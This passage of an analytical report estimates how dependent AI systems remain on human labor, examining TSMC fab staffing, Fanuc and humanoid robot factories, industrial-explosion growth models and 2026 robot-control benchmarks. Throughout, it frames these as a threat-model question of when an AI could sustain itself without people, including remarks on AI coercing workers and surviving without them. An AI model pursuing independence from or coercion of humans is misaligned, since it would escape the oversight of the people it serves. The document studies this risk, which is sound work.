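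TSMC almost certainly makes more transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's computing, per employee than it did in 2018. Wafers per employee fell by 25%, so transistors per employee rose if the average wafer held over a third more transistors. That is very likely, because about a quarter of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025 came from 3-nanometer chips, which it did not yet make in 2018 and which pack transistors much more densely. If the average wafer held three times as many transistors as in 2018, an assumed figure, transistors per employee would have more than doubled.

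Transistors matter for Cotra's question of how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AIs. If the same amount of computing needed a third as many wafers, it might need far fewer fab workers, even if machines had taken over no tasks. But greater density alone can't reduce the number of workers to zero. Process steps are the best output measure for judging whether machines are replacing people inside the fab, and wafers are a rough substitute. By that standard, TSMC's figures don't suggest that its fabs are close to running without people.

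### What machines do and what is left

In a modern fab, an automated transport system already carries sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and TSMC has been extending its system to link separate fab areas. Software schedules which box goes to which machine next, and each machine runs its own recipe of temperatures, gases and timings. TSMC also uses AI to find defects, spot failing equipment and estimate a wafer's measurements without measuring it directly.

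Advanced fabs therefore have almost no jobs moving objects from one machine to the next, as Figure 02 did at BMW and Digit does at GXO. The physical work that remains is harder and less regular. People open machines to clean them and replace worn parts, then test that the machines still work to specification. They remove broken wafers and work out what went wrong. They also install new machines and connect them to power, vacuum pumps, cooling water and sometimes poisonous gases.

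Earthquakes create a lot of this work at once. TSMC lost about NT$3 billion to earthquakes in the second quarter of 2024 and NT$5.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025, after insurance. It is developing a system to help its automated transport recover faster, but people would still have to check and repair the production machines.

TSMC's headcount excludes many of the people who do such work. Equipment makers such as the Dutch firm ASML, whose scanners project patterns onto wafers, employ field engineers to install and repair their machines at customers' fabs. If 10,000 field engineers worked in TSMC's fabs, an assumed number, the 2025 figure would fall from 166 wafers per worker to 149. Counting them properly would require each equipment maker to publish its service hours by customer, or at least by country.

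The equipment makers' field engineers matter more than their number suggests, because they can fix machines that the fab's staff may not be able to. TSMC could replace all its technicians with robots and still have to stop production when a scanner needed a specialist from ASML. Shifting repairs from fab staff to the equipment makers would also inflate TSMC's wafers per employee, just as contracting out inflates output per employee in mining.

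TSMC also had more than 1,800 external security staff in 2025. It lists five major suppliers for each of five kinds of material, including blank wafers, gases and chemicals, and these companies all have their own workers.

### What TSMC wants from robots

In October 2026, Altman spoke of robots that would run chip factories, but TSMC's stated aims are more modest. In its annual report for 2025, the company wrote that it was turning its automated factories into "intelligent manufacturing bases" and introducing robots to make its staff more productive. It said the main purpose of the change was to help employees improve their skills, and it did not say how many robots it had or what they did. Its quality department uses automation partly to cope with the staffing demands of expansion. These plans are closer to the future Lee expects than to a fab without workers.

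TSMC may have less reason to cut labor than a carmaker. In 2019, its median employee earned about NT$1.63 million ($54,500), including bonuses, based on figures in the Taipei Times. One percent of TSMC's 2025 revenue is about $49,000 per technician. Robots that replaced every technician but reduced output by a little over 1% would therefore save roughly nothing, even before counting the price of the robots. Pay has probably risen since 2019, and technicians may earn less than the median, but the comparison shows why a fab would be slow to trust a robot that sometimes causes damage.

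By the same arithmetic, a 1% increase in output would be worth about as much as the technicians' wages, so TSMC has a strong reason to buy robots that keep its machines running longer. People also shed particles that can ruin chips, which is another reason to keep them away from the wafers. Robot repairs in a fab could therefore start late and then spread quickly once the robots were more reliable than people. The earlier formula for the cost of robot work would not account for this, because it compares only wages and machine costs.

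### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In his debate with Cotra, Lee raised another obstacle: tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and rarely write down. He thought it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem. An AI that had read every textbook would also lack this knowledge.

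Cotra gave two replies. One is that AI companies would train their systems on exactly these tasks, because automating them would be profitable. The other is that future AIs might learn well enough to do without such training. They would study textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error. She based her forecast partly on companies automating physical and software work at the same time, so she does not expect AIs to start from nothing.

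Some evidence from TSMC supports Cotra's first reply. Employees registered 656,387 trade secrets in an internal system between 2013 and 2025, about 50,000 a year. TSMC also encourages staff to turn their manufacturing experience into standard software procedures, and it combines generative AI with experts' knowledge to diagnose production problems faster. Access to these records would give an AI a great deal of information that no textbook contains.

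But TSMC's training policy suggests that the records leave out much of what employees learn. The company expects 70% of learning to come from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and 10% from formal courses. A technician is also unlikely to register something that seems obvious to everyone on the shift. TSMC hired more than 9,200 people in 2025 while its workforce grew by about 6,700, so roughly 2,500 people, or 3% of the staff, left. With so few departures, new employees nearly always have experienced colleagues to ask.

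The Arizona project is the closest thing to a test of whether this knowledge can be transferred. Lee suspected that the difficulty of teaching it to Americans might be what limits chipmaking in the United States. TSMC's first Arizona fab began high-volume production at the end of 2024, and the company reports good yield, meaning a high share of the chips work. The knowledge can evidently be transferred when the company that has it does the teaching, but in Lee's thought experiment there are no such teachers.

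Trial and error would also be slow in a fab, even for a very capable AI. A wafer takes months to pass through all the steps for an advanced chip, and some faults show up only at the end. If restarting a fab took twenty three-month rounds of full production, each depending on the result of the one before, it would take five years. An AI could shorten this by running many experiments at once or testing a few steps at a time, but it could not make the machines work much faster. It would also need enough working chips to last until the fab recovered.

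Lee's estimate of decades is believable if the staff suddenly disappeared today, but much less convincing if AI systems had already spent years helping to run the fabs. It therefore matters how much of the hands-on work companies record while people are still doing it. TSMC already uses wearable devices to let remote teams work together. If technicians routinely wore cameras during repairs and the company trained robots on the recordings, the robots would start to acquire the knowledge Lee describes. The wearables could also lead to workers following an AI's instructions through an earpiece, as Cotra described.

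### How long a fab can run alone

TSMC's headcount could rise while its dependence on human physical labor fell, for example if it hired thousands of researchers while robots took over its repairs. Much better indicators would be the hours of human maintenance per 1,000 hours of machine operation, including work by field engineers and anyone helping remotely, and how long a fab can keep producing before someone has to go inside.

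Suppose a small fab has 300 machines, three of each of 100 types, and each machine needs human hands about once every 30 days, at random. People would have to step in about ten times a day. If everyone left, the share of machines still running after *t* days would be about *e* to the power of −*t*/30, or 79% after a week. The chance that all three machines of a given type had stopped by then would be 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.21, or about 0.9%. Across 100 types, the chance that at least one type had stopped entirely would be about 60%. Every wafer needs all 100 types, so the fab then couldn't finish any wafers.

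If each machine needed a person only once every 300 days, the fab would reach the same 60% risk after 70 days, ten times as long. These numbers are invented, and real stoppages are not random, since many follow a maintenance schedule. But the example shows that a fab can be nearly automatic from hour to hour and still stop within days of losing its workers. To keep running for years without them, it would need robots that could do the repairs and a supply of spare parts.

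Both measurements are needed. A fab whose robots were steered by people in another building could run for months with nobody inside, but its human maintenance hours would still be high. A fab with low maintenance hours could depend on one rare repair that only a person can do, and without it production would eventually stop.

Fabs already track when their machines stop and why, so companies could calculate both figures from existing records. TSMC or a rival could also run a direct test by keeping everyone out of one production hall for a weekend, with remote helpers disconnected, and reporting how much output fell and which machine stopped first. Repeating the test every year, for longer periods and during scheduled maintenance, would show whether the fab needed less human work or could only postpone it for longer.

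## Robots that make robots: Fanuc and the humanoid makers

Fanuc, the world's largest maker of industrial robots, already runs some of its machine shops unattended through nights and weekends. The company has used robots to make parts for its products for decades. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) described a new factory in which many robots assembled motors. A robot arm needs a motor for every joint, so this was a step toward robots that make robots.

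### What runs unattended at Fanuc

Fanuc makes many of its own parts at its headquarters and two other sites in Japan. The table lists what machines do there, according to Fanuc's *Introduction of Factories* and *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*.

| Step | What robots and other machines do |
|---|---|
| Motor shafts and flanges | Supply of metal, cutting, cleaning, inspection and shipping |
| Cast parts for motors | Casting, unloading, bending and removal of rough edges |
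| Painting | Washing, masking and painting |
| Servo amplifiers, which power the motors | Every step from mounting the circuit boards to testing |
| Finished robots | Transport to the test area and testing |

Fanuc does not say how much of a robot's final assembly its machines do. In its machine-tool factories, workers assemble spindles and heavy units alongside collaborative robots, which can operate safely near people. Fanuc lists no factory that makes steel or computer chips, so it presumably buys these from companies with their own workers.

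According to Wikipedia's *Lights out (manufacturing)*, Fanuc's factories can run unsupervised for 30 days and make about 50 robots a day. The trade site Industrial Automation India repeats the 30-day figure. Fanuc itself claims unmanned operation only for the machining of parts, and only "for long hours, including nights and weekends". The figure of 50 robots a day also looks old, since *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*, from the International Federation of Robotics, put output at about 8,000 a month, or more than 260 a day.

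Visitors to Fanuc's factories see very few people. GE's *More Robots, More Jobs* describes an open day at the company's headquarters, where more than 2,700 robots worked in 20 factories. One worker with what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment drew the whole crowd's attention. BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) quotes a description of perhaps four people on a floor the size of a football field, where "it's basically just robots reproducing themselves".

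That description overstates how much happens without people. According to Industrial Automation India, staff still do preventive maintenance, program the robots and supervise the fleet. When Fanuc moved its motor-parts machining into one new plant in June 2024, it improved the ventilation because cutting fluid had filled the old workshops with mist, which it would have had less reason to do if nobody worked there. Fanuc also automated some machine setup, such as changing the jaws that hold metal in a lathe. This matters more than adding another robot to load parts, because people have to come back after an unattended weekend to set up and repair the machines.

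### Humanoid makers' assembly lines

Humanoid makers are at an earlier stage. Figure AI builds its Figure 03 at BotQ, a California factory that makes only robots. In April 2026, the company announced that it had increased production from one robot a day to one an hour in less than four months. It wrote that it had "demonstrated" the one-hour cycle it needs (KultureGeek, *Figure AI produit désormais un robot humanoïde par heure dans son usine*), but a production line can reach that pace for a while without sustaining it.

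DonanımHaber's *Figure AI, saat başı 1 insansı robot üretmeye başladı* reported that Figure AI expected to build 55 robots that week, which would take 55 of the week's 168 hours at one robot an hour. That weekly output comes to about 2,900 robots a year, less than a quarter of the company's goal of 12,000. Building one robot every hour of the year would produce only 8,760.

The same article reports that more than 80% of robots passed at the end of the line on the first attempt. Up to a fifth needed more work, and diagnosing a failed robot is harder to automate than fitting the same part each time. The line has more than 150 connected workstations and more than 50 inspection points, and each finished robot goes through over 80 tests, including squatting and running.

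Figure AI also redesigned the robot's parts. It had cut many parts of its previous model from metal with computer-controlled machines, but it now uses molds and die casting. El Español's *Estados Unidos marca las normas* (2026) reported that parts that used to take a week now take less than 20 seconds, though some of that week may have been waiting time. Fanuc already uses robots throughout its die-casting factory, so humanoid makers could automate much of their parts production with ordinary robot arms long before a humanoid can assemble another humanoid.

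The next table separates what the main makers have done from what they plan to do. The figure for Agility Robotics' current output is an estimate by Denain and Rivière.

| Maker | Output so far | Target or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Figure AI | more than 350 Figure 03 robots by late April 2026 | 12,000 a year |
| Agility Robotics | about 150 to 500 a year | 10,000 a year |
| AgiBot | 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, by its own count | – |
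| UBTECH | about 4,200 shipped in the first nine months of 2026 | 5,000 of the Walker S series in 2026 |
| Tesla | production began in October 2026, number not given | one million a year in Fremont |

AgiBot has built far more humanoids than Figure AI, but this does not mean its factories are more automated, because a company can reach 20,000 robots by hiring more people to assemble them.

### Foxconn's servers in Houston

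Robots that build AI servers would also reduce AI's dependence on people, because those servers run the software that controls the robots. The best-known attempt is in Houston, where the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn assembles servers for the chip designer Nvidia. In 2025 Foxconn announced that it would put humanoids on the production lines there. CNA's *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* reported that the two companies had been aiming for the first quarter of 2026.

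*Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Foxconn had more than ten humanoids in Texas for "internal use" by October 30, 2026, a figure from the chairman of a Foxconn subsidiary. Foxconn has six factory buildings in Houston, so this is a trial. The chairman did not say whether the robots worked on the lines or had replaced anyone. The subsidiary had introduced two wheeled models that month, one of which bends at the waist to assemble and load things.

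Nvidia has published more about a separate project in which specialized robots assemble the trays it uses to test its GB300 computing systems before shipping them. The Russian site ServerNews reported the results in 2026.

| Task | Success rate | Target | Time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a power bar and fasten it at 16 points | over 95% | 99.5% | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Plug in four cables | 90–95% | – | 40 seconds per cable | 72 seconds for all four |

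If the 90–95% success rate applies to each cable and failures are independent, the robots would plug in all four without a mistake 66–81% of the time. Including the power bar lowers this to 62–77%, so at least one tray in five would need a second attempt or human help. Plugging in the four cables would also take 160 seconds, more than twice the target. Nvidia said the technology was not yet ready for mass use.

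These trays change often and Nvidia makes few of them, so they are a harder test for a robot than a product that stays the same for years. Nvidia and Foxconn have also announced that software from the startup Skild AI will run robots on the Houston lines that build server racks. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* reports that the companies described this as an early commercial deployment, but a success rate for those lines would be more useful.

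### Human hours per robot built

Two measures would show how close robots are to making robots without people. The first is the number of hours people work per robot built, including time spent on parts, repairs and remote help. The second is the share of a robot's parts that machines make without people.

Denain and Rivière calculate that factories producing 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, based on the staffing of battery and car factories. That is 83 to 250 robots per worker per year, or 8 to 24 human hours per robot if each worker does 2,000 hours a year. This first estimate covers final assembly only.

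Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people to build 10,000 robots a year, only 20 per worker, or 100 hours of labor per robot. Denain and Rivière suspect that the factory's real capacity is about 60% of the target, which would mean 167 hours per robot with the same staff. At Figure AI's pace of one robot an hour, one person at each of 150 stations would mean 150 hours per robot, though machines may run many of the stations.

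These estimates leave out the labor that goes into the parts, which is probably more than the labor for assembly. Both can be roughly estimated from Unitree's accounts. Its humanoids cost about $9,000 each to make in 2025, and across all its products materials were 82% of the cost and factory labor 8%. If those shares hold for humanoids, Unitree spent about $7,400 per robot on materials and $720 on factory labor. If everyone in the supply chain earns $7 an hour and a third of the materials cost pays for labor, assembly takes about 100 hours and making the parts takes about 350.

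At 350 hours per robot, making the parts for 10 million humanoids a year would take about 1.75 million workers. This is at least 14 times the staff that Denain and Rivière estimate for the assembly factories. The wage and the one-third share are guesses, and parts makers would become more efficient at that scale. But a company could remove everyone from its assembly line while most of the human work that goes into its robots continued at its suppliers.

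Fanuc is a useful comparison because it makes more of its own parts. It has about 10,000 employees, according to Google's finance page. If it still makes 8,000 robots a month, its own staff spend at most 208 hours per robot. The real number must be well below that, because the same employees also make machine tools, sell products and repair them at customers' factories. A separate headcount for the robot business would allow a much better estimate.

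A company could inflate the share of parts made without people by counting thousands of screws, so it would be better to weight parts by cost. A part should count only if nobody handled it or repaired the machine that made it over a full year. Fanuc's motor shafts might do well on this measure over a weekend but badly over a year.

### Growth without a fixed workforce

As long as making a robot takes human work, the number of workers limits how many robots a country can make. At 450 hours per robot, a million people working 2,000 hours a year could make about 4.4 million robots. Cutting the work to 45 hours per robot would raise the limit to about 44 million. If the hours fell to zero, that limit would disappear. Robots could build factories and more robots, which would do the same, and output could grow by a constant percentage every year until materials, energy or land ran short.

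In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example through cameras and earpieces. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would be about twice as productive, firms would be about three times better organized, and people who had lost office jobs would double the manual workforce. In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers. In the third, atomic-scale machines do the building.

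During the first stage, human hours per robot would fall even though every physical task still needed a person, so the measure could be misleading on its own.

Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once AI-controlled robots could do all physical work, the world's stock of robots would at first double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years.

American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for every dollar of buildings and machinery. If all that value went into more buildings and machinery, the stock would double in about two years. One estimate is that better management by AI could make this two to four times faster.

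Davidson and Hadshar's other method assumes that a $100,000 robot does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories are expensive and building them in weeks would cost far more. Allowing for cheaper AI management brings the estimate back to about a year. They trust this method less, and it assumes much better performance than Figure 02 achieved at BMW.

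They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, and estimate that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. They suggest that the stock could eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that fast copying is physically possible, but not that anyone could design a machine economy that copies itself that quickly.

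### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder estimates the growth rate from input-output tables, which are government records of what each industry buys from the others. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries and show, for example, how much electricity and ore it takes to make a dollar's worth of aluminum. Other tables show which machines and buildings each industry uses and how fast they wear out.

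The calculation assumes that nobody consumes anything, so everything an industry makes has to go into other products, replace worn-out equipment or become new equipment. The faster the economy grows, the more new equipment every industry needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate at which no industry runs short.

A made-up economy with one product shows how this works. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of the product as material and requires 80 cents' worth of machinery, a tenth of which wears out each year. After 50 cents for material and 8 cents to replace worn machinery, 42 cents is left for new machinery. The stock of machinery then grows at 0.42 ÷ 0.80, or about 52% a year, and doubles in about 1.3 years. The same principle applies with hundreds of industries, but the mix of industries also has to shift toward those that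 make machines and metals.

In his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder then models an economy in which computing and robots replace the human workers. Each industry has to buy computing in proportion to the labor it used, and robots for its physical work. A robot costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time. A server costs $425,000, including its share of a data center, and does the mental work of more than a hundred workers. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years.

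| How hard the factories run | Free labor | Binder's robot and computing costs | Ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as today | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the year | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Binder's essay understated the effect of costlier robots and chips. A tenfold rise in the cost of both lengthens the doubling time by 70 to 80%, as the last column shows. Even so, an economy that doubled every two years would be growing more than ten times as fast as today's.

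Allowing for worse ore, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays lengthens the doubling time to 1.2 years, assuming factories run around the clock. If people consumed part of the output, it would be about 2.2 years. Binder also estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if companies can adopt methods better suited to robots.

These figures all describe an economy that has already shifted toward making machines. Starting from today's economy, Binder calculates that energy output would take about four years to double and then about two years to double again. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years. Early in an industrial explosion, total output would therefore barely grow even as robot production rose rapidly.

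Binder's estimate is close to Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting the comparison between factories' output and cost, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his work. Both estimates also assume that machines can do every job.

Readers of the technical series raised another objection, about advanced chips. The tables group products into broad industries, so the average for electronics could hide a shortage of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Binder replied that chipmaking uses a small share of the economy's equipment, so spending more on it could make up for the long wait for new fabs, but he conceded that he had not looked into this in detail. His answer works if money can buy more fabs, but it is weaker if the limit is the knowledge of a few thousand specialists, which Lee believes is a serious obstacle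 in chipmaking.

### When some tasks still need people

Binder responds to Lee's worry about the last few percent by arguing that workers can switch tasks. If machines did nineteen tasks out of twenty, everyone who used to do those nineteen could switch to the twentieth, and production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects the remaining task to be automated by then.

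The argument depends on workers being interchangeable. A retrained truck driver can carry parts to a machine, but repairing a chip scanner takes years of experience. If only one worker in a thousand can do the remaining task, freeing the other 999 helps only as they learn to do it.

The remaining tasks may also be scattered. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) calculate that if machines can do 95% of tasks, chosen at random, they can fully do only about 60% of jobs that consist of ten essential tasks. The other 40% or so would still need a person. Companies could redesign the work so that one person did the leftover tasks for many robots, but this is harder when the robots are at separate mines and power stations.

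Some growth models go further and assume that people will always be needed. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) divides work into thinking and physical tasks. In the model, computing power can replace people at either kind of work, but physical work takes far more of it. This reflects Moravec's paradox, the observation that moving and handling things is harder for computers than reasoning. If no amount of computing can do some essential physical task, workers keep a constant share of income however much computing there is.

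In Bara's numerical example, physical work requires ten million times as much computing as thinking. With computing power growing by 22% a year, machines take over thinking after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. These dates depend heavily on rough guesses. If computing power doubled every year, machines would take over physical work after about 27 years. The model also counts only the computing that physical work requires, not the robot bodies.

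Binder and Bara disagree less about growth than they seem to. Their disagreement is about whether machines will be able to do the essential physical task. In Bara's model, the economy can keep growing with a fixed number of workers, though more slowly. In his example, output depends equally on thinking and physical work, so doubling the thinking while physical work stays the same raises output by about 41%.

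An economy that grew twenty-fold while people still did that task would fail the removal test. Rapid growth in robot output would make the end of dependence more likely, because there would be more money and more machines to automate the last tasks, but it would not show that dependence had ended.

### Automation that pays for itself

Growth also needs financing, part of which comes from wages. Workers save through bank accounts and pension funds, and companies invest those savings in new machines. If machines took workers' jobs too quickly, those savings could dry up before automation could replace them.

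Edhan and Hellman define breakaway as the point where automation no longer needs workers' savings. The economy reaches it when the owners of machines and AI labor save enough of the income these earn to pay for both maintaining all the existing machines and AI systems and extending automation to more tasks.

Suppose an economy earns $100, of which $35 goes to the owners of machines, $25 to the owners of AI labor and $40 to workers. If the owners save 40% of their $60, *S* is $24. If *T* is $20, the economy has reached breakaway, even though 40% of income still goes to workers. An economy could also be almost fully automated without reaching breakaway, if automating the last tasks were very expensive.

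Breakaway continues only if each advance in automation leads owners to save enough extra to pay for the next, more expensive one. Edhan and Hellman show that this can happen even when an advance lowers total output, if it shifts enough income from workers to the owners of AI labor. Slow-growing or falling output would therefore not rule out breakaway.

Nobody could measure breakaway directly from today's statistics, because *T* depends on how much it would cost to automate tasks that machines can't yet do. A rough substitute would be the share of new robot factories, chip plants and data centers that companies pay for from profits, without borrowing or selling shares. UBTECH lost money in 2025, so it had no profits that year to pay for expansion. If robot makers as a group began to pay for their own expansion from profits while human hours per robot fell, including hours at their suppliers,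 that would be much stronger evidence than either trend alone.

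## If robot software improves suddenly: how fast existing machines and factories could replace workers

Binder, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast machines could multiply once they can do all physical work. Some of those machines may already exist. Today's robot arms, vehicles, drones and humanoids form a hardware overhang if better software alone would let them do far more. Factories that could switch to building robots are also part of the overhang. With such an overhang, the number of working robots would stay low until the software arrived, and jump soon afterwards.

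Cotra thinks software holds humanoids back more than their bodies do. In the *Asterisk* debate, she recalled Lee writing that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about robots' bodies.

### What robots can do with a person in control

The body of a robot such as 1X's NEO can do at least as much as a remote operator achieves with it, and possibly more, because the operator usually works through a clumsy headset.

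Binder reviewed recordings of human operators steering robots, which companies make to train robot software. The recordings show a broad range of household and tabletop tasks, mostly done with grippers much simpler than a human hand. He found few examples of robots using tools or applying much force, and he isn't sure whether that is because the robots can't do such work or because researchers haven't been interested in it.

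The gap between a robot's performance on its own and its performance under an expert operator is a rough measure of how much it could improve through software alone. A second gap, between the operated robot and a person using their own hands, comes from the robot's body and the operator's controls, and better software may not close it.

The first gap may already have closed for one task. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes software for other companies' robots, released a model called π0.7. It controlled a two-armed industrial robot that folded T-shirts in 80% of attempts, although the company had collected no folding data on that robot. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization flaws included* reports the company's claim that this matches experienced operators folding shirts with the robot for the first time. Operators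 improve with practice, so a little overhang may remain.

Better control code can also improve performance without a better model or robot. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a Robocurve experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model used robot arms to stand three bottles upright, a task a child could finish in seconds. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With controls that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. The AI processing cost fell from $164 to $13 per attempt, which is still about $190 an hour.

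Software has gone furthest with drones. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* describes a race in Abu Dhabi in which a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions using few sensors and little onboard computing. Most physical work, though, involves handling objects, which a drone doesn't have to do.

### How much of the work needs hands

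Binder estimated what kinds of work an economy built only to produce more machines would need. He used his input-output tables to find which occupations such an economy would employ, then split each into tasks using O*NET, a database of American occupations. He sorted the tasks by the abilities a machine would need to do them. The last three rows of the table divide the one-third of tasks that need movement and dexterity.

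| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Machines that might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, or no longer needed | over half | computers |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | the same machines with sensors added |
| Reading instruments and inspecting | 8% | fixed sensors, drones, robot dogs |
| Hands-on factory work | about 17% | robot arms, mobile robots |
| Hands-on outdoor work | about 11% | few exist |
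| Hands-on maintenance and repair | about 6% | humanoids or similar |

Factory work suits robots best because a company can redesign the building and the flow of parts around them. Robot arms have long been strong and precise enough for this work, but they repeat fixed motions that engineers plan in advance, and this engineering costs several times as much as the arm. Binder expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to do most of this engineering.

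Maintenance has the smallest share and is the hardest to automate, because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. Fabs and power plants also depend on it to keep running. If the AI production stack needed 20 million workers, which is within Cotra's guess, and its work divided up like Binder's tasks, maintenance would take about 1.2 million people. Software that automated everything else would replace 94% of the workers, but AI would still depend on far more people than it could easily coerce.

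The shares are rough because Binder weights each task by how many people do it, not by how many hours it takes or whether production would stop without it.

### Robot control in 2026

The table shows some of the main results from the year to November 2026. The first row is from Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) and the second from Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). The laundry figure is from RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The bin-picking figures are from *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation by PhAIL, a project that compares robot software on identical equipment.

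| Date | Software | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Physical Intelligence, based on π0.6 | Difficult household tasks, in its own trials | 52% success |
| January 2026 | Spirit v1.5 | 30 everyday tasks on real robots, public benchmark | 50% success |
| February 2026 | Physical Intelligence, π0.6 | Work at a commercial laundry | no help needed 92% of the time |
| April 2026 | Best of four open-source models | Moving items between bins, blind test | 5% of a person's output, help about every 4 minutes |
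| September 2026 | Figure AI, Helix 2.5 | Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, company's own trials | 56% success |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 tasks with a simulated humanoid | 61 of 100 attempts |

The bin-picking test is the easiest to interpret. PhAIL ran each model hundreds of times on the same arm with the same objects, and the person running the trials didn't know which model was in control. A robot with 5% of a person's output does 12 seconds' worth of human work in the four minutes between requests for help. If a person needs more than 12 seconds to help it each time, the robot uses more labor than it saves. The tested models were open-source, and companies such as Physical Intelligence have newer ones.

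Robots also do better in places they have trained in. Physical Intelligence reported that adding recordings from Weave, the laundry robot's maker, to the model's general training halved the number of interventions and cut missed grasps by 42%. In a 2026 review, Epoch AI found that moving to new settings was the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations use software adapted to one task in one place. The review also found that robots typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people. A robot running 20 hours a day would do nearly seven hours of human work at a third of a person's speed, but only two hours at a tenth.

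Google started the current approach in July 2023 with RT-2, a language model trained to produce robot movements directly from images and instructions. Google's latest general models are weaker than OpenAI's at controlling a simulated humanoid. On a 100-point scale with credit for partly finished tasks, Gemini 4 Neon scored 46.2 and Gemini 4 Argon 45.5, compared with 71.0 for GPT-6.2 Astra. All nine models that Artificial Analysis tested could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. When they moved a box to a shelf, they squeezed it between the robot's palms.

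### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025, Benjie Holson, a roboticist who spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots, proposed a public test of 15 tasks for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. They included opening doors, using a key and turning clothes the right way out. He wrote that robots folding laundry had made the technology look more general than it was, and that engineers would have to invent new techniques. He expected the hardest task to take a year or a year and a half.

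Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the tasks within about three months. It adapted its existing model to each one, using under nine hours of recordings for most of them. A version of the model without the company's earlier robot training completed none. This suggests that general robot training now transfers to new tasks, and that a company can teach a robot a new skill in days.

The robot's body still made two of the five "gold medal" tasks impossible. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. In April 2026, the Chinese maker Robotera claimed that its robot had peeled one by hand, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

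The rules behind these successes were lenient. Robots may take ten times as long as a person and need only a single unedited video to win a medal, so the software could fail most of the time. In an interview for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimated that each step towards handling such changes takes about ten times as much data. He now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of fifteen.

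The second set of tasks should test robots' bodies more severely. Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, asks robots to catch a thrown egg, drive a nail with an ordinary hammer, throw a yo-yo and put a cover on a duvet. It would support Cotra's view if companies complete these tasks with existing robots and more training, and Brooks and Lee's if they have to build new hands first.

### Touch, batteries and repairs

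The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that today's humanoids will learn human dexterity. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while most robots have almost no sense of touch. Part of the problem is training data. Video of a hand tightening a bolt doesn't record the forces the fingers feel, so robots can't learn dexterity from video alone. In the *Asterisk* debate, Clara Collier mentioned the usual reply, that other sensors could make up for missing touch, as laser sensors make up for weak cameras in self-driving cars.

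Holson's tasks give some evidence against Brooks. Holson had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots have none. Their wrist cameras show the knife bending and the bread compressing, and the software estimates the force from that. This works only where a camera has a view of the point of contact, so it wouldn't help with a connector behind a pipe or a bolt inside a cabinet.

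Binder accepts that robot hands are worse than human ones but thinks this matters little for industry. People with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, farm, weld and do construction work. Engineers can also mount a welding torch on a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't need fingers to hold one. Binder expects the hardest tasks to be working by feel without seeing and routing floppy things such as cables. He guesses that a few percent of tasks would be beyond today's machines even with human-level AI in control.

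For those tasks, engineers could redesign equipment so that a robot swaps a whole module and leaves the fiddly repair to a workshop. Companies built much of the equipment in today's fabs and power plants for human hands, so the redesign would take effect only as they replaced it. Binder expects people to do the leftover work until then, but an AI that has to survive without people couldn't rely on that.

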